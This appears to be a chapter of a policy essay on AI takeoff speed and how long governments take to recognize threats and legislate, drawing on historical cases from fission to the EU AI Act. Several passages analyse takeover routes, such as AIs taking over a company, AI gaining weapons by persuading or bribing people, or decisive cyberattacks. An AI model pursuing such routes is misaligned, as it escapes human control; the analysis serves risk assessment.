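### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

Kokotajlo later found a mistake that he says none of his critics had caught. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), written around the start of 2021, he withdrew the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping a lead of 0.3 to 3 years for several years. He had even thought such a lead was more likely to lengthen than shrink.

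The mistake was to confuse two measures of a project's lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the calendar time its rival needs to catch up. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with the projects if each relies on its own discoveries. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

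In a hypothetical example, a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is one year behind. General progress then speeds up tenfold, and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader's private stock has grown to 130 ideas, the rival is now less than seven weeks behind. The leader would need 1,000 private ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

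He still held that a 30-year lead has been enough for world domination since the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common today, though he had not investigated either claim in detail. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. It could take over the United States government without a war, through lobbying and activism that its technology made more effective, quite possibly after its own AIs had taken over the company. Christiano agreed that a major country might gain such an advantage but doubted that a company could.

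A reader asked whether the lead that matters is the one in ideas. Kokotajlo thought it might be, and if so, the speed-up doesn't lower the bar. The leader always needs 30 years' worth of ordinary progress that nobody else has. Suppose it keeps all its discoveries secret, everyone else publishes theirs, and nobody steals or rediscovers anything. Then

leader's advantage = leader's share of all progress × total progress during the takeoff,

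with both the advantage and the total measured in years of ordinary progress. A company with a 30% share gets 30 years ahead once the takeoff has delivered a century of progress. A company with 10% needs three centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. On these assumptions, that is just enough for the company with 30%.

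This formula no longer includes the calendar length of the takeoff, but that length still matters because secrets leak. Kokotajlo expected spies and defectors to work only a little faster than they do now, because they are people working in human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb. If secrets leak at a steady rate per year, a century of progress spread over ten years gives rivals ten times as long to steal it as the same progress made in one year. This is probably the best reason to think that a slower takeoff would keep rivals close to the leader.

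### Smoke without a fire alarm

Close rivals can't help if they don't recognize the danger. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no event will convince everyone of it. (Artificial general intelligence is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people stay seated because they are afraid of looking foolish. He thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to be embarrassed about leaving.

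He expects the signs of dangerous AI to resemble the smoke, because someone will always be able to dispute them. Even the people closest to a breakthrough tend to misjudge how near it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one. Outsiders know less than the leading project, so they will be even more surprised.

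AI researchers have not given consistent answers either. In a survey of 352 of them, the median estimate for when machines could do every job was 121 years away. When a randomly chosen subset was asked about every *task*, the estimate fell to 44 years. Yudkowsky concludes that waiting for general agreement means waiting until it is too late. If he is right, a slower takeoff would mostly prolong the argument.

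Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that even real fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people sitting with unconcerned actors still stayed in their seats. She thinks people usually escape danger because evidence accumulates, they talk about it, and a few accept the embarrassment of speaking up early. The fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

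A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* brought up COVID-19, the *Challenger* disaster, Chernobyl and global warming. These cases are good reasons to doubt that recognition comes in time, but they don't prove that people are paralysed. Grace concedes that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". She and Yudkowsky disagree about how quickly concern grows while the evidence is still ambiguous, and neither essay gives a figure. If concern grows at all, a longer takeoff helps somewhat, but these arguments don't show whether it helps enough.

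### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that does not depend on one project or AI system pulling ahead of everyone else. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, each employer and ministry has a good reason to use it. As people become less necessary, institutions have less reason to do what people want. These effects reinforce each other, for instance when companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to influence the law. Humanity could therefore permanently lose its influence even if no AI system attacked anyone or made a sudden leap.

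A takeoff that took decades could still end with people gradually losing control. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on balancing, because states combine against an opponent, and here there isn't one. The signals would be things like a fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, which always has several innocent explanations. Lock-in would have no visible date. People might keep their votes and titles until the end, but as Zvi remarks in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, people who nominally control a system and can't use that control have already lost it.

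The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people keep their influence only while someone needs their work. Pensioners don't work, and in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. The reply is that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, who expect to grow old themselves. A closer comparison is with oil-rich states, where many governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes pay little attention to their citizens. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is an exception. Its example suggests that people could keep their influence if they secured it in law and institutions before their work stopped being needed, and a slow takeoff would give them more time to do so.

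Governments would have to start early, because governing may become harder as the takeoff goes on. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects AGI to disrupt politics, first by displacing a large part of the white-collar workforce. He thinks this could make sound, forward-looking policy unlikely. If so, a government that needed three years to act at the start of the takeoff might, for example, need five by the middle.

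### Physical delays

A fast takeoff may also be less dangerous than it sounds. To dominate the world, an AI system or its owners would need not just intelligence but also weapons, factories, money or the obedience of people who have them. Building and testing things also takes time. So even if a system became vastly superhuman in a week, others might still have months or years before its lead became permanent.

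Self-driving cars provide some evidence for delays like this. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, explains that developers have needed field trials to gather the data for each new generation of software. Waymo discovered only after deployment that its idle taxis would gather in a car park at night and honk at each other. If most uses of AI work like this, the speed of deployment determines how fast the technology improves.

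AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will no longer matter. That may well be true of calculations based on current models' weaknesses, but it is less convincing for those based on physical processes, where even a perfect researcher has to wait for results, as in Luuk's simulation.

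The protection that physical delay gives depends on the fastest available route to dominance. Zvi lists advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic-pulse weapons and decisive cyber weapons among the ways AI could bring military superiority. Drones need factories, but cyber weapons need only software and access to other people's computers. If the factories would take two years and a decisive cyberattack two months, lock-in is at most two months away. A system could also get weapons by persuading or bribing the people who already have them. Physical delay is therefore a good argument against specific scenarios, such as a robot army that appears overnight, but a much weaker one against takeover in general.

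Physical delays may also let rivals see a decisive lead coming and act before it arrives. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the United States is about to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China considers attacking American data centres. Such an attack would be balancing with a negative recognition lag, as in Friedman's remark about forecasts. It could stop the leader in time, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers.

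### Who has the faster advisers

AI might also shorten the time needed to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress fast enough to overwhelm institutions designed for a slower world, but they see AI as part of the solution. Advanced AI could summarize evidence, forecast the effects of policies and draft treaties. If it sped up governments as much as research, a faster takeoff would be no worse than a slower one.

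AI would not speed up every stage of a response equally. In the invented example at the start, the governments need 36 months to respond. If AI makes recognition and decision ten times faster but does not speed up construction or the time the response takes to have an effect, they still need 0.6 + 1.5 + 12 + 3 = 17.1 months. If the same AI shrinks a 60-month window to 6 months, the governments finish almost a year late instead of two years early. If they had finished deciding and building beforehand, they would need only 3.6 months and would respond in time.

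This favours starting early, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. They distinguish preparations that can wait until AI can help from those that can't. They want people to begin designing institutions for new areas of governance now, and to understand the challenges well enough that they need less time to catch up when decisions become urgent.

The leading company would also have better AI advisers than the governments trying to restrain it. It can use a new model on the day training ends, while a ministry has to wait for the release, a security review and a contract. If this takes a year and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, the ministry's model handles tasks about a tenth as long as the company's. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, the same delay leaves it with tasks about a hundredth as long. Faster progress brings a rival that shares in it closer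 in time, which is Kokotajlo's correction, but it leaves an institution with a fixed delay further behind in ability.

Governments could require companies to give them immediate access to new models. They would then be taking advice from a product of the company they were supposed to control, or from the system they were worried about. An older or independently built model would be easier to trust but less capable. Good advice also wouldn't end disagreement between governments. The leading company can act as soon as its management agrees, while twenty governments would still have to reconcile their different interests. AI could probably cut the time governments spend finding facts by a lot, but the time they spend bargaining by much less.

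### Four variables behind one phrase

Much of this debate is hard to follow because "takeoff speed" can refer to at least four variables, which often, but not necessarily, go together.

| Variable | What it measures | Why it matters for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar duration | The time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Sets how long leaks, argument and politics have to work |
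| Smoothness | Whether capability rises steadily or in jumps | Determines whether weaker systems show the danger first |
| Visibility | How much people outside the leading project can see | Determines when the first recognizable signal appears |
| Capability to lock-in | The time from being able to attempt domination to an irreversible lead | Sets how long a coalition can still win after the system has become dangerous |

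A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists the speed and continuity of takeoff as separate factors. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world grows.

A takeoff can easily be both smooth and fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is terrifying even though the slope is continuous.

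A gradual takeoff can still go unseen by most people. Fermi's team watched their reactor approach criticality gradually by counting neutrons as they added layers, but almost nobody else knew the reactor existed. A jump that everyone can see might even shorten the recognition lag, because a smooth rise has no particular day on which people would become alarmed.

Two takeoffs can have the same duration and smoothness but leave very different amounts of time to respond. Suppose both last four years. In the first, the company publishes test results from the first month, and gaining an irreversible lead requires factories that take another two years to build, so the window for a response is 48 + 24 = 72 months. In the second, the company hides its best systems until month 40, and a cyberattack makes its lead irreversible one month after the takeoff ends, so the window is 8 + 1 = 9 months. A coalition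 that needs 36 months to respond would have enough time only in the first case.

Visibility is probably the easiest of the four for governments to change, since they can require companies to report what they have built. "AI 2040", a policy roadmap that Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, relies on this. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to be extremely open about their AI research so that neither has to race against what it imagines the other is doing.

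The distinction also affects whether it makes sense to hurry now in the hope of a gentler takeoff later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some years before takeoff to get more years during it. This is plausible if outsiders can watch the systems develop and learn from them. If the leading company keeps its best systems secret, outsiders lose years in which they could have prepared and learn very little from the years they gain.

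## How long past threats went unrecognized

Past threats can supply some of the figures missing from the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace. In the five cases below, recognition took from a week to almost three years. Estimates for a single case can vary nearly as much, depending on which event counts as the first signal and which as recognition.

| Case | Shortest defensible interval | Longest defensible interval | Main cause of delay |
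|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 10 months, from the discovery in December 1938 to Roosevelt's first uranium committee | 34 months, from the discovery to Roosevelt's backing for an all-out study of a bomb | Nobody had worked out how much uranium a bomb needs |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 25 days, from the test on 29 August 1949 to Truman's announcement | 33 months, from the first report of suspicious calcium production to the same announcement | Trust in old surveys of Soviet uranium |
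| Yom Kippur War | 7 days, from a detailed report of Syria's plan to the morning of the attack | Almost 5 months, from warnings in May 1973 to the same morning | A harmless explanation fitted the same evidence |
| COVID-19 | 30 days, from the first reports to WHO to its emergency declaration | 73 days, from the first reports to the US national emergency | Doubt about how the virus spread, then hesitation by governments |
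| US recession of 2007 | 2 weeks, from bad jobs figures to the president's call for a stimulus | 11 months, from the same figures to the official dating | Late and unreliable statistics |

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Within weeks physicists had worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting and releasing a lot of energy. These findings all appeared in ordinary scientific journals, where any government could read them.

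President Roosevelt learned of uranium's possible military use in October 1939, when an adviser brought him a letter that Albert Einstein had signed in August. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first research grant was $6,000. That hardly amounts to full recognition of the threat, and even Einstein had written that a uranium bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by boat.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Their figure was much too low, but even a few dozen kilograms would fit in an aircraft. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The head of its American counterpart had been locking the British papers in his safe, and it took a visit from an exasperated physicist based in Britain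 to get them read.

Roosevelt backed an all-out study on 9 October 1941 and approved the construction of the plants in June 1942. The three and a half years between the discovery of fission and the large-scale bomb programme therefore consist of about 34 months of recognition lag and 8 months of decision lag.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive debris, and technicians found some. This was the detection system's 112th alert (Burr, 2009). Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111.

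On 9 September, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave President Truman a cautious memo about the radioactivity. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Laboratories then analysed more samples, a panel of senior scientists endorsed the result, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

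This is extremely fast for a government. But on 20 September, eleven days after Hillenkoetter's memo, one of his offices issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

In October 1946, analysts in the Office of Reports and Estimates expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that their projections became more precise but less accurate as they did more analysis.

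They had evidence that should have led them to the opposite conclusion. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun to make distilled calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures. Shipping papers later showed the calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow.

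In a June 1947 paper, the analysts wrote that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because a project of that size would need more uranium than the Soviet Union had. Their figure for Soviet uranium came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about. The same paper included a worst case in which the Soviets kept pace with the wartime American programme and had a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. That date was only about four months after the first actual Soviet test, much closer than the estimates that replaced it.

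Reassuring explanations persisted until the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. A State Department official, commenting on an estimate dated 1 July 1949, mentioned evidence of a finished Soviet plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. He suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

After the test, Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months, which is roughly true counting from mid-1950. The committee's chairman read out the "most probable" date, which was wrong by almost four years. Steury adds that none of the office's roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, so inattention probably contributed too.

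### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. The CIA had said in that morning's bulletin that neither side seemed "bent on initiating hostilities".

The CIA had information about Syria's war plans months before the attack on Israel in October 1973, according to the declassified reports reviewed in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012). In the spring, CIA sources had access to parts of Syria's plan to assault the Golan Heights, and a report in May warned that it would be naive to think Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was bluffing. In mid-September, a report described Syrian troop movements as preparations for war disguised as training. A report on 29 September described the plan of attack, in which at least four divisions would advance on a front 80 kilometres wide, and in some cases listed the tasks of individual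 brigades.

Penney shows that, contrary to the common view, analysts discussed the warning signs and wrote about them, but judged that there would be no attack. Sadat had threatened war repeatedly for two years without starting one, and both armies had held similar exercises before. The analysts also thought a war made little military sense because the Arab states would lose it. They were right that the Arab states would lose, but Sadat and his Syrian ally could still gain if the war restored Arab prestige or made the great powers impose a settlement. The CIA had made almost exactly this point in its own estimate of May 1973.

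The Americans also assumed that Israel would know if it was about to be attacked. But Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review of Intelligence Failures in the Yom Kippur War* recounts that by early October the Israelis were less sure of themselves and had asked for guidance, which nobody gave them. This closely resembles the smoke experiment, because each intelligence service took some comfort from the other's calm.

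Israel's leaders did not expect war until the early hours of 6 October 1973, according to the partial report of the official inquiry, *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974). They then had perhaps ten hours to call up the reserves, but their plans assumed at least 48.

### COVID-19 and the recession

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that it was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. On 30 January the committee agreed that it was, and WHO declared one. By then WHO knew of 98 cases outside China. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January,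 so a faster committee would have saved about a week.

Governments then took much longer than that. The United States restricted travel from China at once, but President Trump declared a national emergency only on 13 March, and Britain told people to stay at home on 23 March. It isn't obvious whether this was a recognition lag or a decision lag, because the two look the same from outside. Leaders may have believed the warning in January but been unable to decide what to do, or they may not yet have recognized the threat because they thought the outbreak would die out or stay in Asia.

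The official announcement of the recession came long after policymakers had begun to respond. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body whose committee dates American recessions, announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. The committee waits deliberately to avoid having to revise its decisions. Policymakers acted much sooner. On 4 January 2008 the government reported that unemployment had jumped from 4.7% to 5.0%, and two weeks later President Bush called for a stimulus, which became law in February.

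Policymakers missed the size of the problem. In August 2008, official statisticians still estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.3% in the spring. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, partly because it was worried about inflation. The stimulus that Congress passed in February 2009 was about five times as large as the one a year earlier. Judged by the size of the stimulus, recognition took around a year.

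### Signals, noise and leaders

The best-known account of failures like these is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages in 1941, and the surprise attack still succeeded. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory clues around them. A signal looks obvious after a disaster because the disaster has shown which clues mattered. Before then, she wrote, it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", a phrase the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes.

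The idea that warnings get lost in noise fits the Yom Kippur War well, and also the first weeks of 2008, when the statistics were noisy. It fits the Soviet bomb less well. The calcium was a strong signal, since several sources reported it and it had no plausible use outside a nuclear programme. The analysts noticed it and interpreted it correctly, then set it aside in favour of a number they trusted more. The idea hardly fits fission at all, because the signal was on the front pages and people lacked a calculation.

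In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that major warning failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. In his view, the people who collect information seldom make the crucial mistakes, and professional analysts make them only occasionally. He concludes that better organization cannot prevent such failures.

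One of Betts's reasons is that opposite habits both lead to disaster. In October 1973 officials ignored raw warnings because finished analyses were reassuring. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974 they gave too much weight to the latest raw reports and too little to the analysis, so a rule that would have helped in one case would have hurt in the other. Betts also notes that the United States already had institutions like those proposed for Israel after 1973, such as stronger civilian intelligence, and it was surprised too.

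Betts's argument fits the weeks after WHO's declaration, when governments had been warned and many still waited. It partly fits fission, although the obstacle there was a committee chairman rather than the president. It doesn't fit the American side of 1973 or the Soviet bomb, where analysts gave their leaders the wrong answer. Betts would probably reply that analysis and decision influence each other, so the line between them is artificial. That is fair, but it makes his claim about leaders harder to test.

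False alarms explain part of the delay, even when everyone is reasoning sensibly. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility and could no longer win arguments with his intelligence officers. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues came to him every year with predictions of war, and he denied them every time. He was wrong only about the two world wars, so by the number of correct forecasts his record was excellent.

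### Detecting an event and judging its meaning

To recognize a threat, somebody has to detect an event, and then somebody with power has to judge correctly what it means. These steps can take very different amounts of time. Scientists detected fission at once, but it took almost three years to settle what it meant militarily. The analysts could see the Syrian divisions for weeks but misjudged them until the day of the attack.

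Better sensors shorten the time it takes to detect a threat. The Air Force had been routinely flying filters to catch radioactive debris only since the spring of 1949, and without them the Soviet test might have stayed secret for much longer. But seventeen days after the filters caught the debris, the office was still predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953.

In 1973, more observation of the same kind would have given analysts almost no new evidence about whether war was coming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they think there is a 5% chance of war, or odds of 1 to 19. Troops would certainly mass on the border before a war, but there is also a 50% chance that they would do so for a peacetime exercise. Massed troops are therefore twice as likely if war is coming, so seeing them raises the odds to 2 to 19, or just under 10%. A second photograph of the same tanks,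 or a hundredth, leaves the odds unchanged, because the tanks would be there for either a war or an exercise.

Evidence is far more useful when an exercise would not explain it. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. If such an evacuation was ten times as likely before a war as during an exercise, the odds of war become 20 to 19, slightly better than even.

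This also explains why the judgment in September 1949 was so quick once the radioactive samples had reached the laboratories. Chemists found fresh fission products, which earthquakes don't make. Few warnings identify their cause so clearly, and an opponent who expects to be watched will try to disguise his preparations, as Egypt and Syria did by calling theirs an exercise. Even in 1949, Washington could learn from the samples only that Stalin had a bomb, not what he would do with it.

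### Weaknesses of the sample

Five cases are too few to support an average, and they are not a random sample. One reason, as the veteran American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence*, is that successful warnings tend to go unnoticed, since it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. If Israel had mobilized in September 1973 and Sadat had called off the attack, the analysts who predicted war would have looked wrong, and Elazar would have seemed to raise a second false alarm.

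Even threats that were recognized in time can be classed as intelligence failures. In October 1962 President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missile sites in Cuba two days after an American aircraft had photographed them, early enough to get them removed. Betts nevertheless cites a study of the episode as a case of intelligence failure, because analysts had judged a month earlier that the Soviets were unlikely to send such missiles. The typical recognition lag is therefore probably shorter than the famous cases suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

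The table also omits threats that were recognized quickly but never materialized. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and within seven weeks President Ford had called for the vaccination of the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, and it caused a rare nerve disorder in some of them. A government that wants to recognize every real threat early has to accept some false alarms like this one.

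The choice of the first signal also depends on hindsight. December 1946 looks like the right starting point for the Soviet bomb because the Bitterfeld engineer turned out to be important. Other sources at the time pointed to slow progress, and if the Soviet programme had failed, we would now count those as the signals and the calcium as noise. The American inquiry into the 1973 war called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", but added that "what may seem so clear now did not, could not, seem so clear then". The shorter intervals in the table are therefore safer to use, except for fission, where nobody disputes what the first signal was.

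Another reason for caution in applying these intervals to AI is that none of the five threats grew by improving itself. The coronavirus came closest. It spread exponentially and later produced more contagious variants, but those took most of a year to appear, and infecting more people did not improve the process by which it mutated. Similarly, disguising an exercise in September did not make the Syrian army better at disguising one in October.

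When a threat speeds up its own growth, the harm from a delay in recognizing it depends on when the delay occurs. In Chan and colleagues' model, a five-month delay spans slightly more than one doubling at the start and about five at the end. Five months is about how long the threat of the Yom Kippur War went unrecognized, by the longest measure.

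## How long legislation takes

Once a government accepts that a threat is real, it still has to authorize a response, which in a democracy often means passing a law. The resulting decision lag is easier to measure than the recognition lag, because parliaments record the date of every step. In the cases below, the decision lag ranged from about two weeks to more than three years.

### Bills in Congress

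*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents on AI, including bills and enacted laws. It mentions three measures that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment: changes to the systems used against human trafficking (435 days), AI training for government purchasing staff (445 days), and a research fellowship in flood forecasting (664 days).

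These three examples come from a footnote about slow lawmaking, so they don't show how long legislation takes on average. None of them deals with danger from advanced AI either. A hydrology fellowship is unlikely to have caused a fierce political fight, so most of the delay probably came from waiting for Congress to consider it. Congress might consider an urgent bill sooner, but one that threatened the business of large companies would meet resistance that the fellowship didn't.

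Most bills never pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. CCIA campaigns against separate state rules, so it has a reason to count generously. Congress usually enacts only a few percent of its bills.

The record of enacted laws is misleading for anyone still waiting for one, because it leaves out earlier failed attempts. Suppose a bill has a one-in-four chance of passing in each two-year Congress and takes 15 months when it succeeds. The recorded lag will be 15 months, but on average three Congresses will have failed to pass the bill first, which adds six years.

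Many laws also leave the details to an agency, which lengthens the implementation lag. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, says federal rulemaking typically takes two to three years from proposal to final rule. If an agency started only after a law passed, and the law took 435 to 664 days to pass, the whole process would take a little over three to almost five years. The length of task that AI can complete would double about six times in 664 days at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's newest tasks.

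As of 2 December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The bill that came closest was the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They released a draft on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and introduced the bill on 23 July. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to start again, and the Republican president could veto the result.

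The June draft of the FRONTIER Act might even have slowed some responses, because it would have stopped states from passing certain AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan's new version would let stricter state laws stand.

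### Europe and the American states

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal set strict duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators spent much of 2023 arguing over what to do about the models behind it. They reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal.

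The rules then took effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, test models, order their withdrawal and fine their makers. If the release of ChatGPT was the signal, the EU took 32 months to impose any duties on such models and 44 months to be able to enforce them.

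The high-risk duties, which were the core of the original proposal, were also due to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, so the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, which took effect in late July 2026, days before the deadline. The duties now begin in December 2027, six years and seven months after the original proposal, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay became law in eight months, so the EU can evidently legislate faster when it faces a fixed date and enough of its members agree.

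American states have been quicker. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect three months later. The bill was a second attempt. The same senator had introduced a stricter one in February 2024, which the governor vetoed exactly a year before signing SB 53. The decision lag was almost 20 months counted from the first bill's introduction, and under nine months counted from the second's.

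New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she signed only on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers must start to comply on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

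Colorado replaced a broad AI act before any of its duties took effect. The governor signed the act in May 2024, and the legislature postponed it until June 2026. On 14 May 2026, he signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements". So a signature can be a poor sign that a response is coming, because companies can lobby against the law throughout the implementation lag.

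### Emergency laws

Congress can move far faster than this. It passed the Patriot Act after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, a $700 billion bank rescue after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and the CARES Act, an economic relief package, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Law | Start of the count | Time to signature | From signature to first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | 38 months | 8 months to the first bans, almost 42 to the high-risk duties |
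| California SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Patriot Act | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 45 days | Same day for many powers |
| Bank rescue | Lehman's failure, 15 September 2008 | 18 days | 25 days to the first purchases of bank shares |
| CARES Act | National emergency, 13 March 2020 | 14 days | 7 days to the first small-business loan applications |

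In each emergency, something had happened that nobody could deny. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, and share prices had one of their worst days in decades. The House passed an amended version four days later.

Officials could also draw on existing proposals, plans and data. The Bush administration sent Congress a draft eight days after the 2001 attacks, and much of it consisted of surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. By April 2008, Treasury staff had written "Break the Glass", a plan to respond to a banking collapse mainly by buying bad mortgage assets. In 2020 the tax authority already had the bank details of millions of households, so it could start sending them money about two weeks after the CARES Act became law.

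Almost everyone also agreed on the goal, whether it was to prevent another attack, keep the banks open or keep households solvent. The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 to 1 and the CARES Act by 96 to 0. Agreement on the goal may matter more than agreement on the means. Within weeks of the bank rescue, the Treasury concluded that buying shares in banks would work better than buying their bad assets, and the law was broad enough to allow it.

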